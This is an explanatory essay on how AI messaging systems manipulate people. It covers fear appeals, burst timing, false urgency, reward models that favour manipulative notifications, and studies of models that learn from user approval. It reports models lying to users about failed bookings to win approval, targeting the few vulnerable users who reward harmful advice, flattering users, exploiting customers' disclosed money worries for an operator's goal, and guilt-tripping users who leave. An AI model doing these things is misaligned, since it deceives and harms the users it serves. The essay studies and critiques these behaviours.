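# Manipulation in AI-generated messages: fear appeals, message timing and misleading claims, and how their effects are measured

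## What makes a persuasive message manipulative

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Until recently philosophers seldom studied it for its own sake. Robert Noggle, in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), finds it mostly in older debates about consent to medical treatment and about advertising. Software has since made it a practical problem, with AI systems now writing chat replies, companion-app messages, sales copy, scam texts and push notifications. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day. They consider much of its influence harmless or even useful, so anyone judging a messaging system must tell the harmless influence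 from the rest.

In an invented case, a public agency issues a flood warning for a town. Within minutes, the AI assistant in an insurance app starts messaging a customer there who has no flood cover. It sends ten messages at two-minute intervals, then one more ten hours later. The messages warn that the family could lose everything tonight, say that only three policies are left, and promise cover for all flood damage. The flood warning is real, but the limit of three policies is false and the policy excludes some kinds of flood damage.

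The false limit is easy to condemn, but the rest is harder to judge because a family without flood cover does have something to fear and may well be better off with a policy.

### Five kinds of influence

The same insurer could push the same policy in quite different ways.

| Kind of influence | How it works | A message of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can inspect and reject | "Your area has a flood warning and your home policy excludes floods. Here are the price and exclusions of one that covers them." |
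| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning | "Picture your children's faces when the water comes in. Could you forgive yourself?" |
| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | "Only three policies left." |
| Coercion | Removes every acceptable alternative | "Add flood cover by midnight or we cancel your home insurance." |
| Nudging | Rearranges the options without forbidding any or much changing what they cost | "Your renewal options are below, with flood cover at the top." |

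Google DeepMind researchers developed the definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) and built experiments on them in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Both papers treat deception as a special case of manipulation. The message about the children's faces shows why the two are worth separating, because it is manipulative but contains no false statement.

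Manipulation interferes with how a person makes a decision, whereas coercion does not. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Online Manipulation* that a coerced person still reasons perfectly well. A customer threatened with cancellation, for example, gives in because she understands the threat.

Nudges are harder to classify. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a person's weakness. By this test, a nutrition label is clearly not manipulative. They are less sure about a message from the state of Minnesota, which told citizens that 90% of them pay their taxes in order to get the rest to pay. The figure was true, but the reason for quoting it may not have been clear.

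The word "persuasion" causes a lot of confusion in this literature because papers define it differently. Susser and colleagues reserve it for rational persuasion, while the DeepMind papers use it for both rational persuasion and manipulation. When a study finds that an AI system "persuaded" people, it may therefore have found rational persuasion, manipulation or a mixture. Everyday influence often mixes the two, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body.

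### The dispute over the definition

Philosophers agree about many clear cases of manipulation and disagree about what makes them so.

Susser and colleagues argue that hiddenness makes influence manipulative. If a person knows that someone is trying to influence her, she can weigh that fact, and the decision stays hers. In one of their examples, friends parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. They are tempting him but not manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing. In another, he plans to spend the evening drinking, though he agrees that he should not. Other friends, who know that he worries about his weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He decides not to drink, and they have manipulated him even though he would call this the better choice. On this account, exploiting a weakness is the usual means of manipulation,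 and tailoring the message to one person's weaknesses makes the manipulation worse, but only hiddenness is essential.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks this view gets ordinary cases wrong. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She cancels, even though the guilt trip can be completely obvious to her. Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases the target either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted and acted on bad reasons. That reply is consistent, but it strains the ordinary meaning of "manipulation".

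Klenk's deeper objection is that requiring manipulation to be hidden makes it depend on the victim. If a customer sees through a salesman's trick, the trick no longer counts as manipulation, although the salesman has behaved exactly as before. Responsibility then tends to shift to the customer, who should have been more alert, and policy towards educating the public. The problem is worse for software that sends identical text to many people, some of whom will see through it. Susser and colleagues can partly answer the objection because they also define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, but their account still excludes obvious guilt trips.

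Noggle looks instead at what the influence does to the target's mind. In his 1996 account, beliefs ought to be true, attention ought to go to what matters for the choice, and emotions ought to fit the situation. A manipulator tries to push one of these away from its ideal. His 2025 version, which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats all manipulation as inducing a mistake. This can include pressure such as nagging, which he argues works when the target gives in against her own better judgement. Critics doubt that pressure always works like this. It is also unsettled whether the manipulator's standard or an objective one decides that a belief or an emotion is faulty.

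Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard for whether it shows that person a reason to. Klenk applies this to reminders from a meditation app. The reminders are manipulative if the designers wanted engagement no matter what, but not if the designers chose them to show users why they might want to meditate. Klenk accepts that this definition makes a great many commercial messages manipulative, and he treats whether they are wrong as a separate question.

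The eleven insurance messages come out differently under each view, though the invented limit of three policies should count as manipulative under all three. If manipulation has to be hidden, the warning that the family could lose everything tonight qualifies when the app singled out this customer because her browsing suggested anxiety, but not when the insurer frightens people openly. For Noggle, it depends on whether the fear fits the actual risk to her house. For Klenk, it depends on whether the assistant would have sent the same words to someone whose house is on a hill. Nobody could fail to notice ten messages in eighteen minutes, so they tend not to count as manipulative under a test of hiddenness. They do count on Noggle's account if she buys against her better judgement just to make the phone stop, and on Klenk's if the app repeats itself simply because repetition sells.

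Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden, which is hard to apply to software. An algorithm that tests thousands of notifications and keeps whichever ones raise sales could settle on messages that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though no person did. Noggle lists several responses to this problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One is to drop the requirement of intent, and another is to say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. The most useful response for judging a product is to ask whether its designers took enough care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

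Researchers who test AI systems often include hiddenness in their definitions of manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, defines manipulation as strategic and covert, although its list of tactics includes coercion, which is usually not covert. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) makes hiddenness part of its test for identifying manipulation and considers separately whether the manipulation is wrong. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often operates covertly". Two benchmarks can therefore give different results for the same model because they count different things as manipulation.

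The DeepMind definition seems the most workable for judging messages. El-Sayed and colleagues require a manipulative message to exploit biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresent information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making. An auditor can look for either tactic in the text without knowing what the recipient noticed. The definition is weakest on emotion. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body appeal to emotion, but few people would call them manipulative. Fear can also match the actual risk, as it may when someone is warned of a flood.

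### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows if the attempt to influence them succeeds. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation, on their account, always involves process harm but only sometimes outcome harm. If the insurance customer buys in a panic and the policy later pays for her ruined kitchen, she has suffered only process harm.

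Few philosophers think this good result would clear the insurer. The common view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed by other considerations. Real danger to a family might outweigh it, but an honest warning would still have been better if it would have worked. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

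If the customer deletes all eleven messages unread, Susser and colleagues would say that nobody has manipulated her, just as a liar whom nobody believes has lied without deceiving anyone. The insurer has still engaged in a manipulative practice, which can be wrong in itself. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and the insurer did this even though its messages had no effect. It is a stretch to call this a harm to the customer's reasoning, since the messages never influenced it.

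Akbulut and colleagues take a firmer line, arguing that attempts at manipulation can harm people regardless of their impact. They also point out that, before a company releases a model, its behaviour is what testers can reliably observe. A message that one customer deletes will also reach others who don't delete it.

The opposite mistake is to infer manipulation from a poor choice. Noggle's encyclopedia entry cites Sarah Skwire, who accused two economists of suspecting manipulation wherever poorer people spent money in ways the economists would not. The customer's purchase of an expensive policy is not by itself evidence that the messages manipulated her.

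### Emotion, timing and claims

Messages can manipulate people through the emotions they arouse, their timing and frequency, and their claims. The insurance messages use all three. The warning about losing everything is a fear appeal, a message that presents a threat to persuade someone to take a recommended action. The ten alerts in eighteen minutes are an example of burst timing, a descriptive label for several messages sent close together, often when the recipient is likely to react. The promise to cover all flood damage is exaggerated rather than entirely false, because the policy does cover some. "Only three policies left" is both a false claim and an example of false urgency, an invented deadline or shortage that presses someone to act before thinking.

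Manipulative tactics commonly overlap. Susser and colleagues report that when drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber tried to log off, some got push notifications about very high demand in their area, and others got messages saying they were $10 short of earning $330. The alerts arrived just as drivers were deciding to stop, and they played on people's well-known preoccupation with reaching goals. Uber's demand maps also mixed live figures with predictions.

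Overlap makes auditing harder. A reviewer who scores the insurance messages one at a time will miss the burst, which appears only when the messages are viewed in sequence.

### From message to harm

A message usually harms someone only after a system writes and delivers it, a person reads it, believes it and acts on it, and the action leaves someone worse off. Suppose an app messages 10,000 households. If half of them read the messages, a tenth of those readers believe them, and a fifth of the believers buy, the app makes 100 sales, and only some of those buyers will regret it. A study that measured belief among readers would find an effect of one in ten, while the effect on purchases across all households would be one in a hundred.

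People can also act on a message without changing their beliefs. For example, a customer might buy a product just to stop the messages that keep making her phone buzz. A study that measured only belief would miss this effect.

Studies measure different steps between writing a message and changing the person who receives it. Benchmarks such as *CogManip* measure what a model writes. Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of manipulative cues (identifiable features such as a guilt appeal or a false promise) a model's propensity, and the resulting change in people its efficacy. They found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Delivery deserves more attention than it gets. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, which helps to explain why AI-written propaganda has spread less than many feared. An insurance app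 with permission to send notifications already has a way to put messages in front of its users.

Most of the evidence on belief and action comes from randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance so that the groups differ on average only in what they receive. The control group gets no treatment or a plain alternative, and its results show what would have happened anyway. This comparison is especially important after a flood warning, because some people will buy insurance unprompted. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If 4% of the control group buys flood cover and 7% of the people who get the eleven messages do, the messages raised the purchase rate by 3 percentage points, which is a 75% increase.

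In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, one group chatted with a model that argued for one side, while a control group read information cards that favoured one side. The difference between the groups measures what the conversation added to one-sided reading. It does not separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of good arguments, which is why the researchers named their measure "persuasive efficacy".

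## Why an AI system writes manipulative messages

The insurance assistant could have written "Only three policies left" for several reasons. The insurer may have told it to invent a shortage, or to sell flood cover without saying how. Or the insurer may have trained the assistant, or the software that picks among its drafts, on data about which messages led to sales.

Each cause of manipulative messages needs a different fix, but people can rarely identify the cause from the messages alone. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two annotators 50 replies that steered a customer towards some option and asked which came from assistants with a hidden business goal. The annotators answered correctly 56% and 66% of the time. Anyone diagnosing a system therefore needs to see its instructions, ranking rule and training data, and should change one of these at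 a time.

### What the operator asks for

The business that deploys a model, called the operator, writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer never sees. If the operator instructs the model to tell people that stock is running out, that instruction explains the message. A prompt that specifies a result but not a method is harder to judge. It comes close to what Klenk calls careless influence, because it doesn't require the model to consider whether the customer has a reason to buy.

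Jiang and colleagues tested such prompts on 15 models, using 540 invented customer decisions with two options each. They first asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend with no business goal. Then they added an operator instruction that began "Your objective in this conversation is to get the customer to" and named the option the model had recommended less often. Each model had clearly preferred the other option, so a swing towards the goal must have come from the instruction.

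Among the nine openly available models, the share of replies that pushed the goal rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. It reached 69.3% when the prompt also offered the model 100 points for success and told it to think about what the customer believes, wants and fears. Google's Gemini models pushed the goal in about nine in ten replies without such encouragement.

Pushing an option is ordinary salesmanship if the assistant argues from the option's merits. The researchers therefore kept a separate count of replies that used something the customer had disclosed to argue for the option. In one case, a customer who was very short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. When the model was given no goal, it recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's shortage of money as the reason.

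Each customer who was short of money had a counterpart who sent the same message but said that money was not an issue. An assistant can exploit that remark too, for example by recommending the more expensive option because the customer can afford it. Targeting was therefore measured as how much more the goal raised exploitation among customers in difficulty than among their counterparts. For the open models, this difference was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. The goal did not raise exploitation any more for customers with nobody to talk to, and it raised exploitation slightly less for those who said they understood little than for their well-informed counterparts.

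Some operators also want the goal hidden. When instructed to hide it and write like a neutral adviser, the open models pushed less often, in 26.2% of replies, but their extra exploitation of money worries barely changed, at 10.2 points.

Models differ in how manipulative they become when given only a goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. The older GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies when given only the goal, though it exploited users' money worries less often than it exploited a lack of them. Akbulut and colleagues also observed manipulative cues from a model that had only a goal, so the problem is not limited to this test. The exact rates may be specific to this test, because the goal always contradicted the model's own advice. Manipulation would probably be less common if a shop were selling something the model would recommend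 anyway.

An auditor can run the same comparison on a real product by replaying a set of customer messages, first with the goal deleted from the prompt, then with the goal restored and a limit added, such as a ban on citing the customer's troubles as a reason to buy. If the replies are still manipulative in both runs, the prompt is probably not the main cause.

### How a notification system picks its words

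A chat assistant usually sends the one reply it writes. Notification systems often write several messages and choose between them, which gives manipulation another way in. Agrawal (2026), in *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition*, surveys the usual parts of such a system. In the insurance app they might work like this:

1. The system chooses whom to message, here the customers in the flood-warning area who have no flood cover.
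2. It chooses what to offer them, and a further component chooses when.
3. A language model drafts several texts for the same offer.
4. A reward model, which is a model trained to predict which text will do better, ranks the drafts.
5. The app sends the winner and records whether the customer taps on it.
6. That record becomes training data for the next round.

The fourth step rests on a pairwise preference:

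P(message i beats message j | user, context)

This is the probability that message i does better than message j for a given user in a given situation. "Better" means whatever the company measures, which is often clicks. A common way to calculate it gives each message a score, s, and converts the difference into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

When the reward model scores two drafts equally, it gives each a 50% chance of winning. Suppose an insurance app tested two drafts of a notification. "See the price and exclusions of flood cover" got taps from 3% of recipients, and "Only three policies left" got taps from 4%. The training label records that the second draft won, but not how many policies the insurer actually had. After many such pairs, the reward model gives higher scores to messages that claim a shortage. If the shortage message scores 0.85 higher than the other draft, the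 model gives it a 70% chance of winning. Because the app always sends the draft with the higher score, the shortage message then appears in every notification, not just 70% of them.

A claim that only three policies remain is worded the same whether it is true or false. Unless the system checks it against the insurer's records, a false claim scores as well as a true one.

The "user" and "context" terms can make this worse. If the reward model also has each customer's browsing history, it may predict an 85% chance of a click on the shortage message from someone who has spent the evening reading about flood damage, and a 40% chance from someone who hasn't. The app will then send the false claim mainly to worried people, though nobody wrote a rule to single them out. It will also stop sending them the honest draft, so it will get no new clicks on that draft and can't find out if the first test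 was a fluke. If half the buyers cancel a month later, the click data won't include that either.

The rejected drafts are the best evidence of whether manipulation comes from how messages are written or how they are ranked. If false claims of shortage appear in 5% of all drafts but 40% of sent messages, the ranking is selecting for them. If the two rates match, the model that writes the drafts, or its prompt, is more likely the cause.

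*PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this type at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. One model turns each video into a written description, and a second uses the description to write notifications in set styles such as suspense, emotion and practical advice. To train the reward model, the company sent different notifications for the same video to small groups of users and noted which had the higher click-through rate, the share of notifications that people click. Given two texts, the reward model picked the one with the higher rate about 74% of the time.

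In live tests, the system's notifications had a click-through rate 14.08% higher than the ones they replaced. If 2% of the earlier notifications drew a click, about 2.3% of the new ones would. This was a demanding comparison because DeepSeek V3, a far larger language model, wrote the earlier texts using retrieved reference material. The number of people using the app each day rose by only 0.067%.

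PushGen's reward model receives the two texts and nothing about the user, so it could not learn to use a tactic only on worried people. Agrawal's survey describes PushGen as using the full formula, including user and context, and as beating fixed templates, but Bie and colleagues report neither. The survey is useful for finding the original papers but is not a reliable substitute for them.

Bie and colleagues did not measure whether the winning notifications misled anyone. Their training examples exclude past notifications that drew many dislikes or led people to abandon the video quickly, which should discourage the crudest clickbait. They found that celebrity names and specific numbers often raise clicks substantially, so they did not use the reward model to train the model that writes the notifications. They warned that the writing model could learn to insert such details even when the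 video did not contain them.

### Training the writer to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write persuasive messages for three tasks: selling electronics based on Amazon product descriptions, campaigning for candidates based on their biographies, and posting on social media about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred. A variant, whose results appear below, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

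The models' prompts included an instruction to stay true to the source material. GPT-4o then checked messages about new items for misrepresentation in the sales pitches and for made-up figures in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
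| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Made-up figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Made-up figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Made-up figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Made-up figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The paper's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. The "188.6% more disinformation" in Qwen's social media posts is a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training runs.

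Some of the errors would matter to a buyer. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone. Other errors are small, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78.

The sales figures don't support the conclusion that the models won by lying. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the trained Llama model's pitches for misrepresentation. Even if all of those had won, rather than half, they would account for only 1.3 points of the model's 5.9-point advantage. Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its sales barely did, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. A safer reading is that choosing winning messages for training did nothing to stop misrepresentation, and that an instruction to be truthful did not stop it either. El and Zou could have also trained a model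 on randomly chosen messages to show how much of the change comes from the training itself.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the written personas with bare demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18% in relative terms, but made-up figures in the election messages showed no average change.

### Learning which users to manipulate

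A model that learns from individual users' approval can also learn to treat users differently from one another. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early on in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting the model acted as a booking assistant whose booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another it acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of these users would reward encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

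The researchers tried two safeguards, with poor results. After they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began talking customers out of booking. They also mixed in standard safety training, which barely reduced the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

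An average over all users would hide this kind of targeting, since 98% of them get good advice. A tester needs to compare the model before and after training, on the kinds of users whose ratings trained it.

### What simulated audiences cannot show

Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure themselves. Their experiment shows what training can do if a few users reward bad advice, but it doesn't estimate how many real users would or how often the problem arises in practice. They argue that the result matters as long as such people exist, which seems right.

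El and Zou's simulated shoppers are even less like real customers. Their personas include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. They had to buy one of two products. They spent no money and never received the watch case, so they could not find out that it wasn't silicone and return it. Real customers can look things up and punish a seller who misled them, and El and Zou accept that this might reduce the misrepresentation. One model also played every shopper, so the trained writing models may partly have learned to produce the kind of prose that this model tends to choose.

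In one check with people, 38 participants compared sales pitches and preferred those from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is decent evidence that the simulation predicted which pitches people like. However, the participants didn't buy anything, and the test did not measure whether they favoured the misleading pitches.

### Training on real approval

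Companies have since trained models on feedback from real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days.

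In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta rewarded a chatbot for earning heart emojis from users, as well as for being helpful and safe. In a live trial, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, from a baseline of about one per thousand messages. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, and the chatbot began saying "bye" about four times as often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

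Neither company reported a model that had learned to single out susceptible users, so the evidence that approval training can lead to this still comes only from simulations. The real cases do confirm the earlier step, in which a model learns whatever behaviour earns approval, whether or not it is helpful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in people's preferences affects the reward and, through it, the model's behaviour.

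Real users sometimes approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Many involved no manipulation in the usual sense, because the users had asked Claude to decide for them. The ratings apply to whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give them, so we cannot tell from them whether the distorting replies themselves earned the approval.

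## Judging fear appeals and other emotional pressure

A system trained on clicks or approval may learn to frighten people, but some fears are reasonable, like the insurance customer's fear of a flood. Fair and manipulative warnings persuade in much the same way, so it helps to know how fear works before judging whether someone has misused it.

### How a fear appeal works

The most widely used account is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, explains it with a message urging students to wear ice cleats on a frozen campus. In the model, a reader goes through up to three steps:

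1. She judges the threat: how bad a fall would be (perceived severity) and how likely she is to have one (perceived susceptibility). A student in Florida may accept that falls on ice can kill and still ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems high, she judges the remedy: whether cleats prevent falls (response efficacy) and whether she could find, afford and use them (self-efficacy).
3. If she believes both, she accepts the message and will probably act on it. If she doubts either, she rejects it.

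Someone who rejects the message at the last step is still afraid. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026), a paper on fear in language, notes that people who feel threatened but helpless may deny the message or avoid it. An insurance customer who believes a flood is coming but can't afford the policy might mute her phone and miss a public agency's evacuation order.

Witte's model predicts when fear will work but doesn't cover whether using it is fair, so a dishonest seller could use the model to write an effective appeal. The promise to cover all flood damage makes the remedy look more effective than it is. A reviewer who checked only the frightening sentences would miss this promise because it is meant to reassure.

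### How well fear works

The largest body of evidence comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled experiments from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who got a frightening message with people who got a milder one or none. The researchers combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score, and the frightening messages moved it by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The average person in the fear group therefore scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

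The effect varied widely between studies, partly in the way Witte's model predicts. Messages that assured people that the remedy works, or that they could carry it out, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that did not. The average effect was also 0.43 for messages about one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those about repeated actions, such as exercising. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility averaged 0.39, while those that stressed neither averaged 0.12, which is not clearly different from zero. Fear appeals also worked slightly better on audiences with more women.

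Fear might sell insurance fairly well because buying a policy is a one-time action, but adding more fear may not help. In 21 samples that tested at least three levels of fear, the strongest messages did no better than the moderate ones (a difference of −0.05, with a wide interval from −0.34 to 0.24). "Your home could flood" may therefore sell about as many policies as "You could lose everything tonight".

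Experimenters randomly assigned people to messages within each study, but these comparisons are across studies, and campaigns for one-time actions may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the results. The samples also have little in common with an insurance app's customers, since more than half consisted of university students and about four in five came from studies about health. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear appeals may work less well when they come from a company with something to sell, but too few studies described the source to test this.

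People have long disagreed about whether fear appeals can backfire. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, also in the US, is convinced that they don't work. Worthington cites a 2013 review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, who warned that a strong threat without a credible remedy can push people towards unhealthy behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals backfired on average, though the appeals were less effective without reassurance.

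Fear appeals can work on average and still fail in particular cases. In a bulimia study in their data, the frightening message had an effect of 1.40 with reassurance and −0.60 without it, though each figure comes from only 22 people. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study in which the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to promote vaccination, but the pictures increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

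Fear also seems to change attitudes and intentions more reliably than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles on vaccine messages, most published since 2020. Fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. In the larger meta-analysis, however, messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility did change behaviour.

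A similar gap may exist for sharing. In *When Fear Backfires*, Cheung-Blunden and Zhou (2025) had 593 Canadians read ten tweets, either about everyday life or about border security and terrorist attacks. Participants chose how many they would share and then summarised them. More fearful participants wanted to share more tweets than calmer ones did, but they wrote shorter summaries of the threatening tweets and spent less time on them. The title is too strong, because the threatening tweets did not make readers more afraid than the neutral ones did, so the study compared fearful people with calmer people, who may differ in other ways. Summarising tweets also takes much more work than sharing them.

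### A test for a fair warning

This evidence does not show whether a given warning is fair, because a false warning can work as well as a true one. Five questions help to tell them apart.

| Question | Answer for the insurance messages |
|---|---|
| Is the threat real? | Yes for the town, but the public warning doesn't show that this house will flood. |
| Does the message state its size correctly? | Probably not. "Everything" and "tonight" would need a flood map and a forecast for her address. |
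| Does the remedy work? | Only in part. The policy excludes some kinds of flood damage. |
| Is there time to check? | Less than there should be, because the insurer invented the limit of three policies. |
| Who gains? | The insurer, from every sale. |

It is easy to answer the third question too generously. Some flood policies start only after a waiting period, and if this one does, buying it tonight won't cover tonight's flood. Even a policy that starts immediately only pays for flood damage and doesn't keep a family safe. Asking a mother to picture her children's faces when the water comes in arouses fear for their safety, which she would protect by leaving the house rather than by buying insurance.

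Some of these answers matter more than others. A warning is misleading if its threat is invented or exaggerated, or if its remedy is useless, whatever the sender's motives. Lack of time to check counts against the sender only if the sender caused it. With a smoke alarm, for example, the fire causes the urgency. Profit doesn't make a warning manipulative, since an insurer can earn money from an honest one and a charity can exaggerate for a good cause, but it is a reason to check the other four answers more carefully.

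The plain message quoted earlier, which offered the customer the price and exclusions, nearly passes. If the policy has a waiting period, the assistant should add: "Cover starts in 14 days, so it won't help tonight. Follow the agency's safety advice first." The customer might still be afraid of the flood, but the insurer would not have caused that fear.

These questions deal mainly with facts, so they are less useful for judging a message that is entirely accurate but uses alarming language. Researchers can test whether the language alone can weaken someone's reasoning.

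### What emotional wording does to reasoning

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested emotional framing on 200 short arguments from educational websites, each containing one of five fallacies, such as attacking a person instead of their argument. Four language models produced 800 emotional versions meant to keep the faulty logic. Some added a personal story or a mental picture. Others used loaded words, for example changing "don't like" to "hate" in an argument about K-pop.

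Three people read each argument, named the emotion they felt most strongly, chose one of the five fallacies or "none", and rated how convincing the argument was. The researchers scored the fallacy labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when people miss a fallacy or name the wrong one. F1 was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5%. People mainly became worse at identifying which fallacy an argument contained. They still noticed that something was wrong with 86% of the emotional arguments, compared with 91% of the originals.

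The emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Most ratings were at the bottom of the scale, as expected for textbook fallacies. If the result holds for better arguments, emotional wording can do process harm with almost no outcome harm, and a company that only asks customers whether a message convinced them will miss the process harm.

Readers who reported fear did worst, with an F1 of 0.283, compared with 0.437 for those who felt nothing and 0.528 for those who felt enjoyment. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because fear was the emotion readers reported least often and the models usually failed to arouse the intended emotion. Readers may also have felt uneasy because an argument confused them, rather than become confused because they felt uneasy.

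Chen and colleagues also did not include versions that a model had rewritten without adding emotion, so some of the drop in the main result may come from the rewriting itself. In an earlier check of a wider set of models and methods, about one rewrite in nine had changed the underlying fallacy, and the researchers then excluded the method that did this most.

### Guilt and curiosity when users say goodbye

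Emotional pressure also works through guilt and curiosity, and the best evidence on these comes from companion apps, which offer AI characters as friends or partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that some users say goodbye before they close such an app, so the app can detect that they are about to leave. Across three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

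The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye, and two researchers classified each reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The most common type of manipulative reply suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer or described physically holding the user back.

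GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the researchers supplied the goodbyes, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". The 37% figure also excludes Flourish; including it lowers the figure to 31%. A clingy reply also doesn't show that the company asked for one. For example, users create many of the characters on Character.ai and may have written them to be possessive.

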